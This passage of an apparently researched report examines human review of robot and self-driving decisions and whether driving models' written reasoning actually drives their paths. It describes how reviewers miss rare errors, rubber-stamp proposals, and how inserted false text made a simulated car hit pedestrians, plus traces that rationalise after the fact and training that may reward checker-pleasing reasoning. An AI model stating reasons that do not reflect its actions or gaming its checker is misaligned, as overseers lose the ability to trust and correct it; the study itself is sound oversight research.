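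Because SRT-H outputs its next step in words, a surgeon could approve "clip the duct" before the robot moves. The surgeon could then catch a step in the wrong order, but would still have to watch the instruments in case the robot carries out a correct step in the wrong place.

Newer research is extending what such robots can learn. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses openly available surgical videos for training. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) has a robot assist with the thread while a surgeon sews, and concludes that this is feasible. The surgeon works with the robot throughout, which should help maintain attention and skill. But the surgeon also has a demanding manual task, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under that condition.

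Whether a manual task helps people notice a robot's mistakes probably depends on the kind of task. In the 1993 experiment, participants learned nothing from managing the fuel about the malfunctions that the automated routine had missed, so the more closely they attended to the fuel, the fewer malfunctions they saw. A surgeon who is sewing already watches the thread, and will notice if the robot lets it go slack because the next stitch becomes harder. An active task should therefore help most when doing it well depends on what the robot has just done. Entering notes on Uber's tablet did not meet this condition, because the operator had to look away from the road. Nobody seems to have tested this idea on surgical robots, so it remains an inference from the older experiments.

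Keeping surgeons skilled is a longer-term problem. Suppose a surgeon removes 200 gallbladders a year and a robot takes over nine-tenths of them. If the remaining 20 are the ones the robot couldn't manage, the surgeon gets only difficult cases and loses the routine ones that used to build the skill for them. A hospital could avoid this by reserving some routine operations for the surgeon to do by hand. Trainees would need these operations even more. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were depending on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills. Similarly, the first surgeons to supervise learned robots will have trained without robots.

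Researchers could use animal tissue outside the body for an experiment that is impossible on a patient and very hard to stage on a public road. They could have the robot complete a long series of operations correctly, then aim one clip at the wrong duct without warning the surgeon. They could record when the surgeon looked at the clip, when the surgeon told the robot to stop, and whether the clip had closed by then.

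## Whether reviewers catch wrong decisions, and whether explanations help them

A reviewer at an approval gate can still give the wrong answer to a direct question, as the agent in Austin did. The reviewer's job seems easier than a safety driver's, because the robot waits and the reviewer knows from the request when to look. But when the robot has already proposed an answer, the proposal can sway the reviewer.

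### Reviewing when errors are rare

Suppose a fleet of robots sends human reviewers 100,000 proposals, 100 of which are wrong. The reviewers catch 80% of the wrong proposals and reject 2% of the right ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Right proposals | 97,902 | 1,998 | 99,900 |
| All proposals | 97,922 | 2,078 | 100,000 |

The reviewers reduce the rate of wrong actions from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,900. But only 80 of their 2,078 rejections are warranted, so they hold up 25 sound actions for every wrong one they stop. If each review takes 20 seconds, they also spend about seven hours reviewing for each wrong action they catch. The delays and the work are worthwhile if a wrong action can kill someone, but not if it only puts a box on the wrong shelf.

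A single reviewer sees little of this benefit. Someone who reviews 1,000 proposals a week sees one wrong proposal on average, but rejects about 21. Twenty of those rejections are needless, and each may bring a complaint about an idle robot. Most wrong actions that are approved cause no accident, so the reviewer never hears about them. After a few months, approving by default may start to seem sensible to the reviewer.

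Performance scores can also encourage reviewers to approve proposals without looking. The careful reviewers in the example are right 98.0% of the time, but someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time, and faster. On proposals like these, that person would score better on both of Waymo's measures, correctness and handling time, although Waymo's real questions may have more evenly split answers. A company can avoid the problem by separately tracking the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch and the share of right ones they reject.

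An 80% catch rate may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the people reviewing the robot's actions caught 30%, 70 of the 100 wrong actions would go ahead instead of 20.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of them on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. The experiments didn't test shares below 10%, so they don't show how many errors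 reviewers would miss if only 0.1% of decisions were wrong. But reviewers who do well in a test with many errors will probably do worse on the job, where errors are rarer.

Epping and colleagues also tried two remedies on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images that needed labels. People also labeled images with known answers, which gave them feedback. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these known images were cancerous instead of a fifth, and when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Airports similarly insert fake threats into X-ray images of baggage, as Cymek (2024) notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. A robot company could also plant wrong proposals in a reviewer's queue.

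### Automation bias and anchoring

People show automation bias when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or follow its recommendation despite evidence against it.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others believed they were double-checking boards that an industrial robot arm had already inspected, and saw its marks around the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images, then missed five in the last 80. Students who checked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. Both groups uncovered almost all of every board and took their time, so a supervisor reading the logs would have thought that both had inspected the boards diligently.

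The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen that requires one click to accept a decision and a form to reject it would therefore encourage reviewers to accept.

In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot's recommendation, many of them even when they thought it might be malfunctioning. They trusted it too much at both low and high levels of transparency.

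Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but didn't help when it was wrong. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They avoided the bias but did about as well as people with no help. Motional's remote staff are more exposed to anchoring than an agent who gets only an open question about where the cones lead, because each request they receive includes a proposed plan.

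Trained staff may resist these effects better than students and online volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much less of it. However, the physicians who missed most of the planted errors were also experts.

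### Time pressure and approval fatigue

Accepting a proposal is nearly always faster than checking it, so a hurried reviewer has a reason to accept. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) aims to test whether hurried people over-rely more on advice they receive before forming their own answer.

An experiment on approval screens gives an idea of how long careful checking takes. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions proposed by software agents. Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged six unsafe requests and six sound ones. In one unsafe case, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent has filled the report with raw invoice data that the user had told it not to send.

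| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

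People who saw linked evidence approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those who saw a short description. They also took twice as long, so a robotaxi company would need twice as many agents to keep its queue the same length. Linked evidence also led people to reject more sound requests, which matters far more when nearly all requests are sound. Hossain and colleagues estimate that linked evidence did about 8 percentage points better than the plain log, but their range runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

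Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users of AI agents said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about AI agents and computer files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, because they might otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

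In the randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve each action allowed 96 of the 238 actions in which the agent overreached. Another group wrote rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts, but in the first randomised sample, this blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking every time. The experiment doesn't show how quickly people's checking declines as they receive more prompts. Measuring this would require giving similar reviewers different numbers of prompts.

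Approving a whole plan at once reduces the number of requests, but a robot's surroundings can change between approval and action. Asking only about risky actions is more promising, and the approval gates and uncertainty thresholds described earlier are meant to do this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that, for software agents, this is the only approach claimed to provide both high security and low fatigue, and also the only one that no commercial product uses.

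### Adding a second reviewer

In the worked example, adding a second reviewer who is as good as the first and makes errors independently would cut the number of wrong actions that go ahead from 20 to 4.

Suppose that 15 of the 100 wrong proposals look fine on the screen, perhaps because a parked van hides a pedestrian from the camera. Everyone misses those 15, and each reviewer also misses five of the other 85, so one reviewer still misses 20. Two reviewers with the same screen both miss the 15 and, on average, 0.3 of the rest, so the second reviewer prevents fewer than five wrong actions instead of 16. If either reviewer can refuse an action, and their needless refusals are independent, those refusals nearly double to about 3,960. A second reviewer with a different camera view would help far more.

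The second reviewer may also put in less effort. In Cymek's experiments, people searched images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs who worked one after the other. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, although they found about as many targets. Those who couldn't see the marks showed no sign of reduced effort. Pairs outperformed single inspectors in both experiments, so a second check helped even when the inspectors weren't fully independent.

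Taking a majority vote can make decisions worse, because it amplifies any mistake that most people make. In data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, panels of seven students missed more cancerous cells than individual students did when 10% of the cells were cancerous.

### Whether reasons and confidence help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right. The system was about as accurate as the participants, and its advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help people notice when a machine's reasons were bad.

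Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them answer first. This reduced over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, more than showing explanations did. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people have little reason to check an explanation if checking it is as much work as doing the task. By this account, an outline around a school bus's stop arm should help a remote agent, who can check it at a glance. A sentence saying that the bus seems inactive saves no work, because the agent must still look at the bus.

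Reasoning traces can also be hard to check because they are long, change course or leave out steps. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long traces overwhelming and lost track of the reasoning when a model corrected itself. Driving models often produce traces of only a sentence or two, so omissions are probably a bigger risk than length. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people were poor at noticing missing steps, and greater agreement with a model was associated with lower detection of its errors. A reviewer could therefore mistake a trace that never mentions the stop arm for a complete one.

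*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an AI's explanation mislead people. Participants judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with or without help from a second AI model that checked facts. The analysis focused on 280 sentences where this model was least confident. Without help, participants were right on 71.3% of the sentences the model had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. With only the model's search results and quotations, these figures were 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second increase could easily be chance. When participants also saw its reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than people without help on those it had misjudged. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance.

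Even the best version stopped helping once participants had more practice, and at that point the full explanation with a confidence score made them less accurate overall. Remote agents who answer requests all day get far more practice than these participants did, so a company can't assume that a screen that helps trainees will also help experienced staff.

### Evidence from robots and driving

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to robots in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Their 57 participants, who had experience with AI but weren't professional drone operators, reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection software was wrong about six of them. Participants saw only the software's verdict, or also had a dashboard of explanations, or could question a chatbot about the alert.

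When a participant's first judgement was right and the software was wrong, the participant kept the right answer 57% of the time with no explanation, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot. Overall accuracy still rose, from 62% without explanations to 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot, because the explanations mostly made people follow the software. The software was correct on 14 of the 20 alerts, so anyone who simply followed it would have scored 70%. Trust ratings were nearly the same for the dashboard (4.20) and the chatbot (4.23), so they did not reflect how much more often participants abandoned right answers with the chatbot.

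*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result, using plans for a simulated robot that moves balls between rooms. Thirty people each judged two plans per condition. On average, they correctly accepted or rejected 1.52 plans without an explanation and 1.76 with one, while their trust in the planner didn't change significantly. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and each one revealed whether the plan was right. Even with that help, people got 12% of the decisions wrong. A real robot can't supply such an explanation, because a robot that could detect that its plan was wrong wouldn't propose it.

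Other studies measured only what people thought of the robot. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives with accurate or faulty explanations. Faulty explanations lowered people's comfort and their opinion of the car's driving, although the driving was identical. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people rated a robot as more dependable when its explanations were richer, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither study tested whether people would stop a wrong action. People's confidence in their own checking is also a poor guide to whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents were about equally confident across tasks, although the share of defects they caught varied substantially.

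Nobody seems to have published the most relevant experiment, in which trained remote operators would review a vehicle's proposals, some of them wrong, with and without the model's reasons. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) recruited 14 experienced remote operators, but it assessed the usability of an interface for sending commands to driverless cars. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment with surgeons who approve the next step of a robot controlled by a learned model, either. Without these experiments, results from file-sharing agents and fact-checking can indicate which screens are likely to help reviewers, but not how many wrong robot actions reviewers would stop.

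### Four ways to design the review

**The agent answers before seeing the proposal.** A robotaxi's software could show the car's plan only after the agent has said which lane is open. This design, known as cognitive forcing, has the best experimental support of the four, but an early answer helps little if people then abandon it, as many participants in the drone study did. The software could instead lock the agent's answer, compare it with the car's plan and keep the car stopped if the two differ. This works for questions with short answers, but it would be slow if agents had to draw a path from scratch every time.

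**Showing the evidence without the conclusion** did best in the fact-checking experiment, at least until people had practised. For a robot, the evidence could be the camera image or a simulation of the proposed action. *PerceptTwin* (2026) gives an example of why a simulation might help. A plan to pick something up and then open the fridge sounds reasonable to people, who have two hands, but a one-armed robot has to open the fridge first. The mistake is easy to overlook in a list of steps but should be obvious in a video of the robot trying to carry them out.

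None of these experiments directly tested **requiring a reason**. If only rejections need one, people will probably reject less often because it takes more effort, so approvals should need one too. People can also type a stock phrase as thoughtlessly as Bainbridge's plant operators could fill in their logs. The agent could instead click on the bus's stop arm in the picture, or on the place where it should be, which would be harder to do without looking.

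**Reviewers should be allowed to answer "cannot tell".** Jain and colleagues offered a similar option but asked people to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer, so their results can't show how much it helps. In the worked example, suppose reviewers chose it for ten of the 20 wrong proposals they would otherwise have approved, and for 1,000 of the right ones. That would prevent ten more wrong actions but cause 100 delays for each, four times as many as for an ordinary catch. The delays would still be worthwhile at a school bus stop if the car could wait safely. But reviewers won't use the option if the company marks it as a mistake or counts the extra seconds against them.

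## Whether a robot's stated reasoning accounts for its actions

A reviewer can compare a robot's written reasons with the camera image, but it is much harder to check whether those reasons affected what the robot did. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a review for NVIDIA of 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. It calls after-the-fact rationalisation the core risk of models that describe a scene before acting in it.

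Suppose the taxi from the earlier example has stopped opposite a school bus, and its reasoning trace reads "school bus with flashing lights, remain stopped". We can ask four separate questions about that sentence.

| Question | What a "no" would look like | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true of the scene? | The bus's lights are off | Compare the text with the images |
| Does it match the motion? | The planned path moves off | Compare the text with the path |
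| Does changing it change the motion? | The taxi stays put even with "road clear, proceed" in its place | Edit the text and let the model plan again |
| Does it name the real cause? | The taxi stopped for the car in front and would have ignored the bus | Remove the bus from the images and let the model plan again |

The second question concerns reasoning-action consistency and the fourth concerns faithfulness. Researchers often use the third question to test faithfulness, but the third and fourth can have different answers. If seeing the bus makes the model write the sentence and, separately, makes it keep the taxi still, the sentence states the real cause even though editing it would not change what the taxi does. A model can also follow its text when the text is wrong about the scene.

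An auditor who wants to know why a taxi passed a bus mostly needs an answer to the fourth question. A remote agent who approves or corrects a written plan depends on the answer to the third, because the agent's decisions have no effect on the robot's path if the written plan doesn't influence it.

### Whether the trace is true of the scene

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested the driving VLAs Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, and ORION in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Each scenario contained one thing that mattered, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light.

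With a pedestrian in the lane, ORION's text mentioned things that weren't there 50% to 72% of the time, depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 21% for the two Alpamayo models. Within ten metres of a red light, ORION got the colour wrong in 46% of its mentions of the light, and Alpamayo-1.5 in 13%. Testing in CARLA favoured ORION, because its training data came from CARLA and Alpamayo's came from real roads.

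A trace can also be true but irrelevant to what the robot did. There may be a parked van on the right, but mentioning it doesn't explain the car's driving if the car would have driven the same way without it. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell relevant details from irrelevant ones, using 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from the family that Alpamayo-1.5 builds on, scored highest of the 13 models, at 70.6%.

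Part of that gap may come from a tendency to answer "no", which would help a model on some question types and hurt it on others. The questions also ask what influenced the recorded car, not what influenced the model's own path. Still, a model this bad at identifying causes in a street scene seems unlikely to explain its own decisions reliably.

### Editing the text and planning again

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe an earlier test of whether written reasoning matters. Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning, camera images and background information in text. The models still planned well without the reasoning or the images, but did worse without the background text. Song and colleagues therefore proposed the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling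 Hypothesis, that the reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan.

That experiment compares different models, and one that never learned to write reasons may simply have found another way to plan. It can't show whether a model that does write reasons uses them. Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, instead took finished models and edited their text:

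1. The model looks at a scene, writes its trace and plans a path.
2. The researchers edit the trace and insert it as if the model had written it. The images, the record of the car's motion and the random seed stay the same.
3. The model plans again, and the researchers measure the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths.

A model may react to any new wording, even if the meaning is the same. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each trace, measured how far that moved the path, and subtracted the result:

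effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

Half a metre could be a large change in path for one model and a small one for another, so each edit's effect was compared with the effect of blanking the model's cameras, which moved its path by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. Suppose an edit moves a path by 0.9 metres, a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 and blanking the cameras moves it by 3. Subtracting the paraphrase's 0.3 metres from the edit's 0.9 leaves an effect of 0.6 metres, or 20% of the camera-blanking effect.

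The table gives four models' results on this scale, calculated from the distances that Manalu and colleagues report. ORION's results come from DriveLM, a set of recorded scenes with written annotations, and the other models' come from NVIDIA's driving recordings.

| Edit to the trace | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0% | 7% | 26% | 7% |
| Replace it with dots of the same length | 3% | 1% | 17% | 8% |
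| Swap in a decision from another scene | 14% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Rewrite the decision, such as "nudge left" to "nudge right" | 19% | 15% | 10% | −1% |
| Negate it, such as "stop" to "no need to stop" | 18% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted mostly to whether there was any proper text. A row of dots changed their paths more than a sentence with the opposite meaning did. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on DriveLM, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to one dataset.

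Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its text moved the path hardly any more than rewording it did, but changing the text's meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. This is probably because the images already contain most of what the model needs. Without text, it plans much the same path from the images, but text that contradicts them pulls the path partway towards a different one. The decoupling hypothesis therefore looks roughly right for ORION but too strong for Alpamayo-1.5.

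Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak, but whether 19% is small depends on what it is compared with. Their comparison is with blanking the cameras, which is about the most drastic thing anyone can do to a driving model. It would be more useful to compare how far the path moves with how far it would have to move to follow the edited text. At 35 mph, a car covers about 100 metres in 6.4 seconds but only about 40 if it brakes firmly to a stop, so following "stop" instead of "continue" would move the end of the path by nearly 60 metres. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. But that is an average over many kinds of edit, and some, such as changing a nudge left to a nudge right, require a shift of only a metre or two.

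The measure also does not record direction, so a half-metre shift in the path after an edit counts the same whether it moved towards what the new text specified or away from it.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

In scenes where the models' unedited text called for a move to the left or right, the KAIST researchers also checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and in 66 of 74 from NVIDIA's recordings. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give.

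This looks damning for the Alpamayo models, but the shape of the road may explain part of it. If the researchers measured the endpoint from the direction in which the car was initially facing, as is usual, a bend would shift it even when the car stayed in the middle of its lane. Over 100 metres, on a curve with a radius of one kilometre, the shift is roughly

100² / (2 × 1,000) = 5 metres

A driver would barely notice such a curve, but it would hide a one-metre nudge in the other direction. A car may also nudge right to pass a truck and return to the middle of its lane within six seconds, so the endpoint wouldn't show the nudge.

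Both problems would affect AutoVLA less if its statements were mostly about turns. Its left and right paths on DriveLM ended a median of seven metres apart, which suggests that many of them were. The examples of left and right statements that Manalu and colleagues give for Alpamayo are about nudging around obstacles, and Alpamayo-1.5's left and right paths ended a median of one centimetre apart. The test may therefore have differed greatly in difficulty between the two models, even on the same recordings.

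If bends and returns to the lane completely masked the nudges, the match would be about 50%, close to what Manalu and colleagues found. The shape of the road could therefore in principle explain most of the mismatch, although they don't discuss this. Measuring sideways movement relative to the lane would show whether it does.

### Removing the object that the trace names

To test whether the text responds to the scene, the researchers took the object named as the reason in each model's trace, such as a stopped truck, and used image-editing software to remove it from every frame, along with its shadow and reflections. After checking the edited images by hand, they had 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then generated a new trace and planned a new path from the edited images.

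None of the new traces implied that the erased object was still there. This is good evidence that the models use the scene to generate their traces, and don't just produce typical sentences about driving.

The new path didn't always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a truck on the left. With the object gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Both runs used the same road, so a bend in the road can't explain the mismatch. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

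Object removal comes closest to testing what an auditor cares about, which is whether the stated reason caused the action. If the taxi's path changes when the bus is removed, the bus was a cause. The trace may still have been right if the path stays the same, because the taxi may have had two sufficient reasons to stop. For example, if there is a bus opposite and a stationary car in front, the taxi will stay where it is when only one of them is removed. An examiner would have to remove each object separately and then both together.

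The test also can't detect a cause that the trace leaves out. Suppose the taxi always slows down next to parked vans but doesn't mention them in its trace. Erasing the objects it does mention wouldn't reveal this, so the examiner would also have to erase some that it doesn't mention.

### Three verdicts on Alpamayo-1.5

Nguyen and colleagues also compared text with motion, but looked at speed instead of direction. ORION's motion matched its text on whether to speed up, hold its speed or slow down in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance. Alpamayo-1.5's lowest rate was 13%, when it was approaching a stopped car that blocked its lane. Much of the mismatch close to an obstacle occurred because the model braked early and was soon crawling at a steady speed, while its text still called for slowing down.

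When the researchers replaced the text, the ranking reversed. They wrote several texts that should have made ORION brake and one that should have made it accelerate, and only the one about accelerating made it brake more than usual. They then took a text that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. It shortened the planned path at 82% of the steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order had almost the same effect (81% and 0.43 metres). Repeating the single word "depicts" had a larger effect, shortening the path at 90% of the steps and by 0.85 metres on average. ORION's text therefore affects its path, but not through its meaning. The text and speed probably match so closely because both respond to the same images.

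Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text it was given. On an empty street, a false sentence about a car ahead shortened its planned path over the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, and a sentence about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the false sentence during a simulated drive, the car travelled 20 metres less than usual in the first 5.9 seconds. On another route, the model kept reporting nonexistent obstacles, such as animals and speed bumps, and got stuck in all four attempts. With a written instruction to accelerate, it finished the route in all four.

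This influence can be dangerous. The researchers put an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Without this text, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a car that filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a trade-off, because text that steers the car explains its actions better, but errors in the text also affect its driving. The results are also a good reason to set a limit outside the model that no text can override, like the half-metre rule on the Fraunhofer humanoid.

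Chembu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. They took a scene in which a car accelerates through a green light and gave the model five false reasons in turn: a pedestrian approaching, a red light, an instruction to speed up, a left turn and a right turn. The five resulting paths looked the same, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's past motion, leaving the model with little more than the inserted text.

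| | Manalu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 recorded driving events | Simulated streets unlike the training data | One recorded scene |
| Inserted text | Altered versions of the model's own sentence | Invented reasons to brake or accelerate | Five invented reasons |
| Check on the insertion | Put the model's own text back in | Put the model's own text back in | None described |
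| Measure | Distance between paths, less the paraphrase effect | Forward distance, in single plans and while driving | Whether the paths visibly spread apart |
| Verdict | Weak influence | Strong influence | No influence |

The first two studies reached different conclusions from effects of similar size. In a single plan, the KAIST edits moved the path by 0.5 to 0.6 metres on average, and the false sentences in the simulator shortened it by 0.3 to 0.4 metres. The KAIST researchers found their figure small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras, while the Uber researchers found theirs large compared with the ordinary variation between plans. The 20-metre difference built up because the model planned repeatedly, each time from a slightly slower start and with the false sentence in place.

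The simulator probably exaggerated the effect as well. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on real images, so it may perceive CARLA's scenes less accurately and rely more on its text. Nguyen and colleagues regard their effect sizes as upper limits. But their results also show that text about braking shortened the path and text about accelerating lengthened it, which the KAIST distances can't show.

The finding of no influence is the weakest of the three. Chembu and colleagues present it as an existence proof from a single scene, and on an open road with a green light, the images alone may determine the path. That can't explain why the text still had no effect once the images were hidden, but a technical fault might. Alpamayo's path planner works from the language model's stored internal state, so if the software swapped the words without recomputing that state, the path couldn't change. Nguyen and colleagues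 did recompute it, and then confirmed that reinserting the model's own text gave exactly the same path.

Another result from Chembu and colleagues also suggests that words can sometimes influence the planned path. In a separate test, they asked the models to plan for a changed situation that they described in words, such as a light turning red. Alpamayo-1.5's path shifted in the right direction in only 16.8% of 1,000 cases, and some of those shifts may have been due to chance.

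The evidence as a whole suggests that the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's text influences its path, modestly on real images and more strongly when the images are unfamiliar. The two larger studies also both found a weaker effect in Alpamayo-R1 and almost none in ORION.

### Training a model to mean what it writes

NVIDIA has tried to train a closer link between a model's text and its path. After the usual training on examples, it trained Alpamayo-1.5 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and one of the rewards was for paths that match the text. Text has a stronger effect in Alpamayo-1.5 than in Alpamayo-R1, which suggests that this worked. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, the newer model also has a stronger language model and more training data, which could explain some of the difference.

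Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward is also why Alpamayo-1.5 scores 34 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2 on their questions about causes. They propose that a model rewarded for explaining normal driving forgets how to reason about anything else. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on only three models trained with different rewards.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that matching the text to the path isn't enough. In 200 scenes, they compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning, and found that its paths often improved even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They therefore wanted to reward every link in the reasoning. Their own model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then plans a path. A second model, which they call Pinocchio,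 checks five links:

- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path fits the justification

The driving model gets one reward for passing these checks and another for planning a path close to a human driver's. The researchers trained it on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany.

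| Training | All five links consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for the path alone | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for the path, and for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward for the path, and for passing Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio made the traces more consistent with a small loss of accuracy, but nearly four in ten still failed at least one check. The gain over the next best method was also modest, and the evaluation favoured Pinocchio because Google's Gemini both labelled the examples it learned from and graded the final results. Human annotators agreed with Gemini on 87% to 95% of the labels, so the grades aren't arbitrary. But a model trained to satisfy an imitation of Gemini will tend to score well when Gemini does the grading.

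Foutter and colleagues also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded properly in both its text and its path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, so the 1.6-fold improvement they report could easily be chance. In one failure, the cyclist scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

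Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing all five checks doesn't prove a trace is faithful. If the path came from the text, one link at a time, every link would be consistent. But the links could also be consistent if the model planned from the images and separately wrote a text that fit. Training against a checker might encourage this, since a vague justification is easier to reconcile with any path than a specific one. Editing the trained model's text, as the KAIST researchers did with other models, would better test whether the path depends on it.

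The strictest version of faithfulness may not be desirable. Foutter and colleagues' definition requires that replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" produce a right turn, with no way for the images to restore the original plan. A car that met this standard would also follow the false text about a clear road in every trial. It would be safer for the car to detect the contradiction between its text and its cameras, and stop.

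### Reasons taken from a planner that follows rules

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the training examples. People or language models that explain a recorded drive afterwards have to guess why the driver acted. A conventional rule-based planner avoids this problem because its software can record each step as it happens: which safety rule applied, which manoeuvres the planner considered, why it rejected some and which one it chose.

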